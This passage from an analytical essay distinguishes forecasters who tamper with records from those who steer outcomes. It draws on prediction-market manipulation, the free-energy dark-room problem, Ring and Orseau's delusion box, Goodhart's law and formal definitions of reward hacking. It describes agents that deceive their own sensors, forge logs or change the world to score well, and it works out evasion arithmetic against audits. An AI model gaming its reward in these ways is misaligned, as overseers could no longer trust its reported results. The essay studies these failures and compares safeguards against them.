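Most of these researchers are clear about the limits of their subject. Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* has separate headings for manipulation and sabotage. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) study traders who change the outcome, and call price manipulation a "different problem". Hanson makes the broader claim in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he calls prediction market prices "especially incorruptible", although he adds that neither the theory nor the data cover every case. He was answering a critic who feared that polluters would corrupt a market on climate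 change. A policymaker who looks only at the price wants to know whether she can trust it, so grouping every threat to the price together is natural.

But Hanson's mechanism works only if betting against the manipulator is profitable. Suppose the river floods on 30 percent of days and a trader buys contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. Anyone who sells to her at that price gains 30 cents per contract on average, so sellers arrive and the price falls. If she has bribed the sluice keeper and raised the chance of a flood to 90 percent, sellers lose 30 cents on average, and traders who hear of the bribe will buy alongside her. They would do the same if they heard that she planned to edit the log. The price may then be a very accurate prediction of a flood she has arranged or an entry she will forge.

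Watching for sudden price moves doesn't solve this problem, because someone who plans to heat a thermometer wants the price to stay the same until she has bought her contracts.

Hanson's *Market Sabotage is Rare*, on Overcoming Bias, deals separately with changed events and concludes that successful sabotage for profit seems limited to people who trade their own assets, do the harm themselves and feel safe from detection. A trader in the Bitcoin contracts studied by Dai, Jia and Yu can nearly meet those conditions, since she can push the price alone, with her own money and under a pseudonym. Hanson's argument is better evidence about attacks on companies than about contracts that a ten-second purchase can decide.

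Steering can also make an event harder to predict. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, each trader pushes the outcome towards her own bet, and pushes harder the further her belief is from the price. Suppose one of two equally cautious traders thinks a project has a 50 percent chance of finishing on time and the other thinks 10 percent. The price in the model is then 25 percent. The optimist is 25 points from the price and the pessimist 15, so the optimist pushes harder and the project becomes more likely to finish on time. With two equally cautious traders, the net push is always towards even odds. A forecaster paid by Brier loss would instead push towards certainty.

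Distorted odds can steer an outcome if people react to them. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* separates the question of whether trades can move the price in an election market from the question of whether the price then moves voters. Rhode and Strumpf's results answer only the first question. But even a price change that lasts minutes can become a news story. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the October 2004 attack cost about $20,000 and was reported in the press, while a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000.

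### Counting a more predictable world as success

Researchers who study performative prediction often look for the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data that results from its own use. This single measure suits a lender, because a bad loan costs the same whether the prediction about the borrower was wrong or led to a high interest rate that made her default.

If the loss measures accuracy, the same number gives a misleading ranking. Recall the first town's fundraising campaign, where announcing a 60 percent chance of success is correct and announcing 100 percent raises the true chance to 80 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split shows where the improvement comes from:

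| Announcement | Loss if the true chance stays at 0.6 | Change through influence | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The second announcement's final loss is better by 0.04. Its prediction of the campaign under the original conditions is worse by 0.16, but its influence on the donors more than offsets this. A developer who reported only the final loss would present a less accurate forecaster as an improvement.

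### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* describes perception and action as two ways for an organism to reduce one quantity. Write $o$ for what the organism senses, $s$ for the causes of those sensations, $q(s)$ for its beliefs about the causes, and $p$ for its model of how causes and sensations go together. Free energy is

$$F = \underbrace{D\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big)}_{\text{error in its beliefs}} + \underbrace{\big(-\ln p(o)\big)}_{\text{surprise}}$$

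where $D$ measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best inference its model allows, and is zero when they agree. Perception lowers the first term by changing the beliefs. Action lowers the second by changing what the organism senses.

Suppose a person's model gives warm skin a probability of 0.95 and cold skin 0.05, so that warm skin has a surprise of 0.05 and cold skin 3.0. If she feels cold and works out that a window must be open, her beliefs improve but the surprise remains 3.0. Closing the window warms the room and eventually her skin. Sitting against a radiator also warms her skin but leaves the room cold. If the target event is the temperature of the room, closing the window corresponds to steering and sitting against the radiator corresponds to tampering. Free energy falls by the same amount in both cases.

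Friston combines perception and action because he wants to explain how living things stay within the narrow range of conditions they can survive. An animal has to perceive the cold and act on it, and using one principle for both removes the need for a separate theory of reward.

Critics objected that an organism that minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the organism's model, which evolution has shaped. A creature that expects light, food and company would find the dark room very surprising and leave.

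This reply works for an organism with stable expectations about its living conditions, but not for a forecaster who states a new probability every morning. If she dams the river permanently, she can state 0 from then on, and her expected logarithmic score falls from 0.61 to 0, the best possible. The reply also doesn't show that an organism with low free energy knows much about its surroundings, since the radiator can keep surprise low in a freezing room. Later versions of the theory add a separate term for the information an organism expects to gain from an action, which gives it a reason to explore.

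### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that sits between an idealised agent and the world and changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. They asked which kinds of agent would use it. The prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, uses the box to make its observations simple and therefore easy to predict.

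Their agents receive everything they know about the world through their observations, so it was reasonable to define every goal in terms of observations. For the prediction-seeking agent, however, this gives the same reward for learning how the world works, making the world simpler and blocking the view. In the river town, counting a forecast as correct if the more likely outcome occurs, the results would be:

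| What the agent does | Correct on its own observations | Correct on the real river |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "dry" every day | 70% | 70% |
| Learns a good rainfall model | 90% | 90% |
| Uses the box to show a dry river every day | 100% | 70% |
| Closes the sluice for good and prevents all floods | 100% | 100% |

The table supports a narrow reading of Ring and Orseau's result, in which an agent that wants to predict well gains by deceiving itself only if its reward depends on what comes out of the box. If somebody else scores the agent on the real river, the box hides useful evidence and lowers its score. But scoring the agent this way doesn't remove the reward for closing the sluice, so a developer who had protected the observations and considered the problem solved would still have an agent with a reason to simplify the world.

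Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because it is rewarded for observations that rule out possible explanations of the world, and observations it has chosen itself rule out nothing. It would also soon stop learning anything from a permanently closed sluice.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Techdirt applies this idea to the threats against the reporter Emanuel Fabian, as well as to schools that teach to the test and hospitals that reclassify patients to improve their results. The warning is useful to anyone who relies on a number that other people are paid to improve.

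The term doesn't identify the remedy, though. Techdirt takes the threats as evidence against the idea that money makes prediction markets truthful. But the people threatening Fabian were trying to change the record, and the traders' estimates of whether a missile had landed may have been excellent. A better way to settle the contract would address the threats, while removing the money would also remove the traders' reason to estimate carefully.

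David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), one of which can arise from luck without any cheating. For example, picking the top scorer among hundreds of forecasters partly selects for luck. Testing forecasters on new questions exposes the lucky ones, but it can fail to catch tampering because someone who edits the log can edit the new entries too.

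"Reward hacking" has a more exact definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues. They compare the reward a developer measures with the reward she really cares about, and call the measured one hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true one. The definition is deliberately general, so that one theory can cover games, robots and language models. How it classifies the steerer depends on what the town enters as its true reward:

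| The town's true reward | Tamperer | Steerer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about real floods | Hacks | Doesn't hack |
| Few floods | Doesn't hack | Doesn't hack |
| No floods that somebody caused | Doesn't hack | Hacks |

The steerer's forecasts are accurate, and she prevents as many floods as she causes, so neither of the first two rewards would reveal her steering. A report that a forecaster "never hacks its reward" can be true even if the forecaster opens the sluice every week to steer outcomes.

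### Which safeguard works against which route

| Safeguard | Tampering | Outcome steering | Genuine improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sensor | Harder | Still pays, sometimes more | Scored more fairly |
| Sealed forecast | No protection | Stops influence through the announcement only | Users get no warning |
| Strictly proper scoring rule | No protection | No protection | Rewards honest reports |
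| Ban on insiders | Stops some people with access | Stops some people who decide | Loses what insiders know |
| Limit on positions | Caps the winnings | Caps the winnings | Pays less for research |
| Accuracy threshold | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |

A more reliable sensor can make steering more profitable. Suppose the town's gauge records the wrong result on a random 10 percent of days, and a trader with 10,000 flood contracts can pay $5,000 to have the sluice opened, which raises the real chance of a flood from 0.3 to 0.9. The chance that the gauge records a flood rises only from 0.34 to 0.82, which adds $4,800 to her expected payout, so she leaves the sluice alone. With a perfect gauge, opening the sluice would add $6,000, more than the $5,000 she would pay. The town should still buy the better gauge, but it should lock the sluice before installing it.

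Sealing a forecast can make tampering harder to notice, because outsiders can't see that the odd readings favour the forecaster. A town that seals its forecasts should therefore publish them once it has finalised the record.

Replacing Brier loss with the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily, but it also increases the gain from falsifying a record. The honest rainfall model improves the expected Brier loss by 0.12 a day and the expected logarithmic score by 0.29. If a forecast of 0.99 turns out wrong, editing that entry gains about as much as using the model for eight days under the Brier rule, or 16 days under the logarithmic rule.

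Barring insiders from trading keeps what people like the engineer with the test results know out of prices, and Macey and Enriques (2026) describe the information in prices as the main social product of prediction markets. A ban also misses many of the people who could manipulate a result. Someone can heat a sensor beside a public road without working at the weather service, and anyone with enough money can push Bitcoin's price.

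Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* proposes limits on how far the price can change at any one time. Their manipulator wants the predicted probability to be high and doesn't care about her losses, so such a limit directly restricts what she can achieve. It can fail against a person who plans to falsify the record, because she wants the profit and would like the price to stay low while she buys. Limits on how much money each trader may put in can fail against her too. The Iowa market lets each participant invest up to $500, but at the half-cent price of the second Paris bet, $500 would buy 100,000 contracts and a payout of $100,000 if enough people were willing to sell. A limit meant to deter tampering should apply to the possible payout instead of the stake.

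If the town pays a bonus for any average loss below 0.10, all three forecasters in the river example collect it with their losses of 0.09. A cheat can also work out from the threshold how much she has to do. The tamperer with the mediocre rainfall model has a loss of 0.21 against the real floods. Each edit in her favour lowers her average over 400 days by 0.002, so she can get below the threshold by editing 56 records, or 14 percent of them. Checking 20 random records against a second gauge would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The town could keep the bonus and pay it only if the records pass those checks, but it would also need the no-influence comparison to catch the steerer.

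### When a single concept is enough

Merging tampering and outcome steering is harmless if the only question is whether a forecaster has any influence. Suppose the town will replace anyone whose score depends on access to the sluice, the log or the engineers. The no-influence comparison, scored from a second gauge, is enough to decide whom to replace. The steerer and the tamperer both fail it, and the town doesn't need to tell them apart.

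A broad concept is also enough when the remedy covers every way of raising the score, as Chan's fixed salary does. Similarly, a biologist who wants to know how an animal keeps warm may not need to distinguish between heating its burrow and lying in the sun.

If the town wants to keep the forecaster and repair the system around her, it also needs the distinction to decide whether to lock the sluice, protect the log or stop the engineers from acting on her forecasts. It can't choose among these repairs from a single figure for "influence".
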